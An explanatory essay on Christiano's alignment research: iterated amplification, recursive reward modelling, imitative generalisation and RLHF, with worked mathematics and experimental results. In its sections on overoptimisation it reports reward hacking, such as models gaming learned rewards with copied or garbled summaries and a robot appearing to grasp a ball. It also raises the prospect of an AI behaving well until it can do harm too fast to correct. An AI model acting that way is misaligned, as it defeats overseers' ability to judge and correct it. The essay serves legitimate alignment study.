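AlphaGo Zero has a network that takes a board position and quickly suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The suggestions are not good enough to play directly, so for each move the program runs 1,600 steps of a search, which uses the network to explore how the game might go, and picks a better move. It then trains the network to suggest the search's choice without searching. The better network improves the search, and the process repeats. In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network and the training distils the search.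 In his own scheme, a person splitting questions replaces the search.

AlphaGo Zero was impressive evidence that a loop like this can carry a system far beyond its starting point. But as one of Christiano's readers noted, somebody wins a game of Go even when both players move at random, so the program keeps getting information from outside itself about how well it is doing. An assistant learning from a team of its own copies has nothing comparable. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this had been part of the reason for running experiments.

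AlexMennen (2018) pointed out a second difference in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People measure a Go program on a single scale, so they tend not to separate its ability from its alignment. A Go program that wins more games is doing more of what its designers wanted, but a planner's assistant might get better at transport policy while becoming less aligned with what the planner wants. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence that the loop can increase ability, but very little evidence about whether it would preserve anybody's intentions. Christiano wrote that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system think for longer would.

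In 2017 Christiano put the chance that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". A reader of the AlphaGo Zero essay was more pessimistic about how long this would take. He imagined OpenAI building general AI as fast as it could, and then building an aligned version with a strict form of the scheme. He gave a 10 percent chance that the aligned version would take no more than five times as long, and a 60 percent chance that it would take no more than a hundred times as long. Those figures are guesses, but a system that took even five times as long to build would fail Christiano's requirement of competitiveness.

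### How errors add up

Large trees of questions give errors many places to enter. Suppose that answering a question means splitting it into three, and that there are four levels below the top. The number of steps is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

If each step is right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹²¹ ≈ 0.30

So a team whose members rarely make mistakes will still make at least one somewhere in the tree more than two-thirds of the time. Not every mistake would ruin the final answer, since the person combining the answers might notice an odd one. But the next model trains on the team's answers, mistakes included, and the model after that trains on the answers of a team made up of copies of that model.

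An obvious remedy is to try each step three times and take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three tries do, so each step is now right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and the whole tree with probability

0.9997¹²¹ ≈ 0.96

This takes three times as much work, which is a small increase for such an improvement. Larger trees need more votes per step, but not many more. A tree with nine levels below the top has 29,524 steps. Three tries per step would almost never get all of them right, but seven would about 99 percent of the time.

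Christiano called this kind of remedy reliability amplification. In *Universality and security amplification* he imagined a group of copies of himself. One day in a million, a copy might have an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. A large group would very rarely have more than one such member at a time, so the others could keep that copy in check.

But the arithmetic depends on the errors being independent, and copies of one model have the same weights and training. If one copy gets a misleading question wrong, the other two will probably answer it incorrectly too, and the vote will be wrong. Suppose each try still fails 1 percent of the time. If a tenth of that failure rate comes from questions that all three copies get wrong together, the chance of getting through the 121 steps falls from 96 percent to about 86 percent. If half of it does, the chance is about 54 percent, and if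 all of it does, the chance is 30 percent, the same as without voting. Adding more copies to the vote cannot fix errors that all the copies share.

Christiano recognised this difficulty, and in the same essay he discussed situations that might affect all the copies together. These are more dangerous, because a clever opponent, or an AI searching very hard for high scores, would look for inputs that fool all of them. Voting also assumes that correct attempts will agree, but two good planners may well recommend different bus routes.

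Recent work with language models has the same strength and the same weakness. The unsigned research note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a method that used voting to get a model through a million steps without an error. The note concludes that when language models check each other, the main limit is how independent their errors are.

### The 2018 experiment

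Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested the loop on five small computer science problems. The assistant was a transformer that began with random weights. The researchers gave it a set of facts and then asked questions about them.

One set of facts described a way of shuffling 64 items, and a question asked where a given item would end up after so many shuffles. The other problems were:

- working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions
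- adding up a function over all the inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network of one-way links
- finding the label that belongs to a whole cluster of connected points, when only one point in the cluster carries it

A short hand-written program split the questions in place of a human expert, so no person took part. To find where an item would be after sixteen shuffles, for example, the program queried the assistant for the item's position after eight, then for where an item starting from that position would be after another eight. It could look up the result of a single shuffle directly. For some problems, it could also check whether the assistant's answers made sense, and it returned a question mark if they did not.

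The researchers trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so that they could consult the program less often. The program stood in for a person, whose time would be expensive. Learning to imitate it took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training on the same tasks took tens of millions of correctly answered examples.

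The assistant learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than an assistant trained directly on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. By the end it answered each question in one go, without needing anyone to split it up, and it may well have solved the questions in a quite different way.

The researchers tracked how errors moved through the tree on the shuffling problem. The assistant was always less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was slightly less accurate on each level of question than the assistant was on the level below. Errors therefore passed upwards, but not by enough to stop the training from working. This result mattered because a training loop with no winner and no answer key might have drifted into nonsense, and in these cases it did not.

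The experiment left the main questions open, as the paper acknowledged. Each problem came with a known way of splitting it, so the results could not show whether people can split up messy real questions. The researchers measured success against correct answers they already knew, but amplification is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The training questions already covered every subquestion that would come up, whereas in a real application somebody would have to assemble such a collection. The experiment also did not test whether the loop preserves good motives, since a network that tracks shuffled items has no obvious way to have good or bad intentions.

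In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei, in *Amplifying AI training*, wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from actual people.

### Recursive reward modelling

A month later, the DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a closely related method called recursive reward modelling. A person trains a first AI, A₁, by judging its results. She then trains A₂ with A₁ helping her judge, A₃ with A₂ helping, and so on. Suppose she wants an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so she uses assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and she can train an AI to do it in the same way.

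Leike and colleagues described both recursive reward modelling and Christiano's question-splitting as forms of iterated amplification, but the person has a different job in each. In the 2018 experiment's version of question-splitting, the expert shows how to reach an answer, and the assistant learns from the answers her method produces. In recursive reward modelling, she only judges how good the result is, and the AI can reach it by any method. Leike and colleagues expected that copying expert reasoning would produce systems that people could understand and trust more easily, but they thought this approach might not be economically competitive because it depends on how good the expert's reasoning is.

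The approach proposed by Leike and colleagues relies on results being easier to judge than to produce. The person judging must also divide up the work without leaving anything out. If she checks a novel's plot, grammar and characters but not whether it copies another book, training may push the AI towards copying. Leike and colleagues suggested having one AI propose how to divide up the judging and another look for what the first had missed.

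They too did not know whether errors would accumulate. If A₁ makes small mistakes as a judge, A₂ may learn larger ones unless the training somehow corrects them. If someone could keep the errors within bounds at every stage, they thought, one could argue that the whole series was aligned, as in a proof by mathematical induction: the first system is aligned, and each aligned system helps to produce another.

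Christiano later described the trade-off in much the same terms. Judging an AI by its results lets it use intuitions that no person could follow, so it can be more capable, but then a group of weaker systems has to keep a stronger one in check. He could easily imagine situations where that would fail. He thought it quite possible that such situations would arise only long after AI had transformed the world, but did not want his research to depend on that. Most people in the field were more willing than he was to try a method and see whether it worked.

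AI debate, another proposal from the same period, also starts with a tree of questions. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, explained on AXRP in 2021 that two AIs argue their way down a single path through the tree until they reach something a person can check.

### Summarising books

Three years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a test with real people. Jan Leike had by then moved to OpenAI, where he and Christiano managed the team that did the work. The researchers wanted to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to summarise novels. People could have judged the summaries by reading the books, but each book took them more than twelve hours.

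The researchers split the books up instead. A program cut each book into passages, about 200 for an average book, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of about ten for the model to summarise, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. Paid workers wrote example summaries at each level and compared pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers used this work to train the model by imitation and with RLHF. A worker judging a summary saw only the text the model had been given, which in the later rounds consisted of other summaries, so people could judge the final summary of a novel without having read the novel. One such judgement took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

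For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two workers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 percent got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but their average rating was much higher.

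Some of the failures were ones that critics of splitting would expect. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. First-level summaries are also likely to omit details that seem minor until the end of a mystery, or a slow build-up of love or resentment if no single sign of it is important enough to mention. Many of the summaries read like lists of events.

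Each level also inherited the mistakes of the one below, so summaries of whole books scored well below the summaries at any individual level. Training on the upper levels of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with a single round of combining, did about as well as one trained on all the levels. The last model the researchers trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they were not sure why.

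Wu and colleagues still thought the approach was practical, and it does show that people can usefully train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. A person could also trace a doubtful statement in the final summary down through the tree to the page it came from. But the project left out much of the scheme. A program did the splitting, and the researchers did not distil the tree into a single model that could summarise a book in one go, because that model would have had to read the whole book. Models can now do that, so novels no longer need to be split up to be summarised. Reading a novel is slow but within human ability, so the workers could read the books and judge the summaries. That made novels a convenient test, but an easier one than the tasks beyond human ability that worried Christiano.

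### Imitative generalisation

In 2021 Christiano still thought amplification was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but he had come to think it had limits. A network learns many things from data that it might never learn from a team of people breaking questions into smaller ones.

His next proposal, imitative generalisation, was meant to give people access to that knowledge. Barnes (2021) explained a simple version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using photographs of dogs. Suppose developers have labelled photographs in which all the huskies happen to be on snow. They want to identify huskies in unlabelled photographs, some of which show them on grass, and the people helping them do not know the breeds. A network might learn that a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. Both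 rules fit the labelled photographs perfectly, but a person can see at once that the first is more sensible.

So the developers do not simply train a network on the labelled photographs and hope. They search for a set of written instructions, z, that people find believable and that also explains the labels:

z* = argmax [ log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ]

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z before seeing any labels, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely she thinks label yᵢ is for photograph xᵢ if the instructions are right. A person can't judge every possible set of instructions, so networks learn to predict her judgements. Once the search has found the best instructions, z*, people use them to label some of the new photographs, and a final network learns from those labels. People therefore handle the change from snow to grass, and the networks only have to imitate people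 on the kinds of examples seen in training.

The method is meant for cases where nobody has written a guide; for dogs, a breed guide would be simpler. Barnes called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, mainly because it is unclear what form z should take. Written instructions covering everything a network knows about images would be enormously long, although amplification might help people use them, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A blind person could in theory label photographs by following written rules for each pixel, but would do much better with a network whose parts had labels such as "floppy ears". Barnes suggested that z might be a network with notes on what each part does. Somebody would then have to make sure that the notes were true, and nobody knew how to write such notes for something like protein folding.

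This was one of the procedures that Christiano broke with his worst-case stories, before he and ARC turned to eliciting latent knowledge.

### Later uses of the loop

Amplification never became a standard way to train AI, but its basic method is now common. Developers have a model do something slowly and well, train a model to do it quickly, and then repeat the process with the faster model. Christiano had thought people would probably arrive at this kind of training whether or not they read his work.

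*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes one example. Its developers trained the model with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving or reached a set number of steps. They then used its answers to train a better starting model and resumed reinforcement learning from there, which made training faster. But rewards drove the improvement, and no person broke questions into smaller ones.

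Deep Cogito, an American start-up that released its first models in April 2025, uses Christiano's method by name. *Cogito v1 Preview* calls iterated distillation and amplification a promising alignment technique for self-improvement, and the documentation for one of the models presents it as an alignment strategy for superintelligence. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the smallest of these models did better than comparable versions of Meta's Llama 3 on several benchmarks. The company wrote in *Cogito v2 Preview* that it wanted a training signal that was not limited by the overseer's intelligence. Christiano wanted that too, but planned to get it by making a human overseer wiser. Benchmark scores measure ability, so they don't show whether a system that gets better at its tasks still has the aims its overseers intended,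 a question AlexMennen raised about AlphaGo Zero.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to that question. The researchers had a language model attempt planning problems, trained the next version on only the successful attempts, and repeated the process. The models became much better at planning without hand-designed prompts or separate planning software. The researchers point out that choosing which attempts to keep amounts to rewarding the model, even though nobody writes the reward down. They consider this a serious safety risk when the choosing happens indirectly, for example when people are more likely to post chatbot answers they like and the next model may train on those posts. Amplification also has an unwritten goal, but Christiano saw this as an advantage because the goal came from a careful person deciding how to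 split a question and weigh the answers. Nobody makes those decisions when the goal comes from whatever the public happens to share.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme as Christiano described it, in which people split open-ended questions, a model learns from the results, and the process repeats for many rounds. Developers did adopt one part of his work, a way of learning from human comparisons, which the book project had used at each level of its tree.

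## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its place in the programme

Every version of Christiano's scheme has to train an AI on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. The simplest way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the judgements without help from AI assistants.

### The procedure

A program that learns a video game by reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can watch and mark all of it. In RLHF, people judge a small sample, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict what they would have thought of the rest. The procedure has four steps:

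1. The model in training produces two or more outputs for a task, and people pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict those choices by giving each output a score.
3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly.
4. People compare outputs from the adjusted model, developers retrain the reward model with the new comparisons included, and the cycle repeats.

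*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could compare outputs consistently much more easily than they could give each one a consistent score, such as a mark out of ten.

Write r(a) for the score that the reward model gives to output a. It turns two scores into a prediction like this:

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

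The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 percent. With a gap of 1.1, the prediction is that people will prefer the higher-scoring output 75 percent of the time, and with a gap of 2.2, 90 percent. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make its average loss as small as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

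loss = −log P(the chosen output preferred to the rejected one)

Suppose the gap is 1.1, which gives a predicted 75% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring output. If she does, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If she picks the other one, it is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If three people in four prefer a to b, the average loss is lowest when a scores about 1.1 higher than b, because the prediction then matches the share of people who prefer a. A smaller gap would add more loss for the three than it removed for the fourth, and a larger one would add more for the fourth than it removed for the three.

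The scores therefore measure how often people prefer one output to another, not how strongly. A slight preference that everybody shares produces a bigger gap in scores than a strong one that people disagree about.

### The penalty for drifting

The reward model has learned only from outputs like the ones people compared, and its scores for anything very different may be meaningless. When developers apply RLHF to a language model, they therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this reward:

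R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty for giving it is β log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

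With this reward, the best possible model gives each answer a probability in proportion to

ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward model has wrongly learned to give high scores to exclamation marks. The starting model answers "Canberra" 20 percent of the time, and that answer scores 1. It answers "Canberra!!!!!" 0.1 percent of the time, and that scores 3. With no penalty, training pushes the model towards the exclamation marks, because 3 is more than 1. With β = 1, the two answers get weights of

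0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54 and 0.001 × e³ ≈ 0.02

so the plain answer is about 27 times more likely. If developers lower β to 0.25, the weights become

0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9 and 0.001 × e¹² ≈ 163

and the exclamation marks win by about 15 to 1.

The penalty doesn't distinguish between good and bad departures from the starting model. If the high-scoring answer had been excellent but one the starting model would almost never give, a large β would still have suppressed it.

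### Robots and Atari games

People had been training simple agents on human ratings for years before 2017. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method could work with modern neural networks, using a reasonable amount of human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real reward from the agent in each. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and took three to five seconds to choose one from each pair. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

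With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward in all the robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons, which a computer generated from the real reward, they did slightly better than those agents. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also gave credit for whatever usually came before success.

The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved at most games and equalled ordinary reinforcement learning at some. In Enduro, a driving game, agents rarely discover by chance how to overtake. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat a comparable one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

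In the best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Writing a reward for a backflip is hard, but people can easily recognise one. People made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and from these the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. In 2016 Clark and Amodei had guessed that a little human feedback might have stopped their racing boat from going in circles, and the backflip result was good evidence that they were right about how little feedback is needed. For the Atari games, the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

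The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally over and over. The fourth step of the procedure matters because the reward model had captured only part of what makes good play, and nobody was comparing the new behaviour to correct it.

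### Learning to summarise

Ziegler, Christiano and their co-authors applied the method to language models in 2019. They trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

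Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the text. The labellers, who were paid to make the comparisons, preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. This worried Ziegler and colleagues, who had told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and even someone working quickly can check that they are copied. So the models had learned to do what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

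The researchers responded mainly by working more closely with the labellers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and let them ask questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts in large batches, and retrained the models between batches.

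This time the results were good. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to the original posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models having learned to write longer summaries. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the summaries of the largest RLHF model, with 6.7 billion weights, to the posters' own about 65 percent of the time. The RLHF models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had been trained only on Reddit posts.

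Stiennon and colleagues then tested what happened when they optimised more heavily against the reward model. They trained a series of models against an early version of it, with lighter and lighter penalties for drifting from the model they started with, and asked labellers to judge the results. At first the summaries improved. With further training they got worse, though the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually, the summaries it scored more highly were ones people liked less. One post was about a landlord who would not mend a fridge. The most heavily optimised model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts used many of the same phrases, whatever the subject.

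### InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. Christiano was again a co-author, though he had left OpenAI by then.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. They wrote good answers to some prompts in a set of about 13,000, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

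Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and still did so 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

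RLHF accounted for only part of this improvement. GPT-3 improved when it was given a better prompt, again when it was trained to imitate the contractors' answers, and further with reinforcement learning. The size of that last gain later mattered in the argument over whether RLHF had sped up the AI industry.

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF carried an alignment tax, making the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French. They greatly reduced this decline by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well. Because people much preferred the aligned model, companies had a strong commercial reason to use the method. Christiano's requirement of competitiveness is easy to meet when a product's quality depends mostly on doing what the user wants. It would be harder to meet if an aligned system had to pass up something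 profitable that its overseers couldn't see.

The paper claims only to have fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves, and not to human values in general. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When aims conflicted, the researchers put helpfulness first during training, even if a request might be harmful, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

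### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

The strange summaries of Reddit posts are an example of overoptimisation. The reward model predicts people's judgements imperfectly, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. This is reward hacking with a learned reward instead of a hand-written one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every stage of every experiment would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

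They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gold score R then followed these curves closely:

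best-of-n: R = d (u − v d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (u − v log d)

The constants u and v depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, u measures how fast the true score improves at first, and v measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

Take best-of-n with u = 1 and v = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration. The peak comes at d = u/2v = 2. For this method the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means picking the best of about 150 answers, and the true score there is 1. If the proxy picks from 60,000 answers instead, d rises to about 3.16 and the true score drops to

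3.16 × (1 − 0.25 × 3.16) ≈ 0.66

Choosing from 400 times as many answers has made the result a third worse. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They distinguished two problems: noise in the proxy's scores, and answers unlike any in its training data. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Then an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better, because half of its lead is luck. This wastes effort, but with well-behaved noise of this kind, harder optimisation still improves the true score. They used the second problem to explain why the true score falls. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers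 well past the point where length helps.

Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation, and so could proxies trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The penalty for drifting had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

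Collecting new comparisons along the way should help more. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

v d log k

This assumes that u and v stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers tested neither assumption. The fresh comparisons reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the noise.

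Later work has found much the same pattern. Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable improvement grows roughly as

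√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how much KL divergence the developers allow. If this holds exactly, someone with 1,000 comparisons who wants to double the improvement needs log M to be four times as large, which means 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is clearly not the way to make a learned reward safe to optimise without limit.

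Some of these results are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep training more capable systems this way, because the damage was gradual and predictable and shrank as the reward model improved. But two limits of the experiments matter a great deal for Christiano's programme. The language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. The gold model was also right by definition, whereas real people make mistakes, as the contractors did in 2017 when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

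### What Christiano wanted it for

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), posted about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF. Since 2015, he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions. He had also thought that simple versions of this approach would run into trouble and might be "totally unworkable".

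Christiano saw two problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Consequences are hard to judge, and an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. His proposed remedies included amplification and adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a model misbehave and train it on them.

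But most researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 weren't interested in these problems, because they thought that training AI on human judgements would fail for more mundane reasons, such as cost. The remedies also depended on RLHF, since amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all involve learning from an expensive overseer. So he set out to show that the basic version of RLHF worked.

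When Christiano joined OpenAI, he considered using computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano then planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. An early attempt in 2017, before transformers, was not promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and wanted to go beyond RLHF by using debate, built up the team that produced the 2019 results. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. After the 2020 work on summaries, some of the team worked under Ryan Lowe to put RLHF into OpenAI's products, while others began the book-summarising project.

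Christiano thought most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time. Before RLHF existed, anyone who wanted to work on its deeper flaws had to tell colleagues that an unbuilt method would fail in ways nobody had seen. Once it existed, researchers could study the failures. He also thought building things taught skills alignment researchers would need whatever method they ended up using. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of those plans were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers get complicated things to work by taking small steps.

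Critics of RLHF often point out that it would not align a superintelligence, but none of the papers that developed it offers it as a complete solution. The 2017 paper presents it as a step towards applying reinforcement learning to complicated real-world tasks. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the results, and suggested training AI to help with the judging, citing Christiano's work on amplification. Ouyang and colleagues called their method "a promising direction" and said much remained to be done. Christiano warned against assuming that any progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

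InstructGPT's developers described their work as aligning language models with what users want, and in the ordinary sense of those words they had made good progress. A reader could easily, but mistakenly, conclude that "alignment" in the sense that worried MIRI mostly required more of the same work.

Christiano thought that improved versions of RLHF, with better feedback and adversarial training, had a good chance of aligning "modestly superhuman AI", and that researchers could leave the most confusing problems until later. This is much less than a full solution, but critics can fairly attack it as a strong claim about a kind of system that nobody had built in 2023.

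### Whether it sped up the race

The most common complaint was that RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by making AI more useful and therefore more profitable. Christiano guessed, wildly by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. By the same reckoning, he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

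His main reason for such a low figure was that RLHF mattered less commercially than people thought. Developers could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers, and as RLHF became more valuable, somebody was bound to develop it anyway. He also doubted that holding it back would have made anyone safer. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more sudden when they found out what it could do. He expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they had systems close to the dangerous kind, so he didn't want that period to be short. Keeping AI bad at doing what people want, he wrote, was like opposing improvements to the tax system so that the public would hate taxes more.

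One reader was astonished that Christiano could say this just after ChatGPT's release. By one estimate, ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months. The reader thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and done as much for AI research as $10 billion of new investment. In his view, RLHF deserved most of the credit because it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

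Christiano disagreed, and thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. On this view, people would soon have realised anyway what the models could do.

Both sides had some evidence, but none of it isolated the effect of RLHF. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Another reader had found the first model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT plainly better from the day it came out. But the models may also have differed in other ways, including their training data. Then in February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies. Christiano's critic took it as a sign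 of what a company gets without RLHF. That argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

The most plausible suggestion in the discussion was that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot probably cares more about the terrible ones. If so, Christiano was too quick to treat imitation as nearly as good as RLHF.

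Once Christiano and the critic gave numbers, their disagreement was smaller than it had sounded. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. These figures cover the whole effect of ChatGPT, so they can't be compared with Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work. The critic worried more about how many companies had joined the race, and thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories already in it. Christiano agreed that more people entering the field might matter more than the effect on timing.

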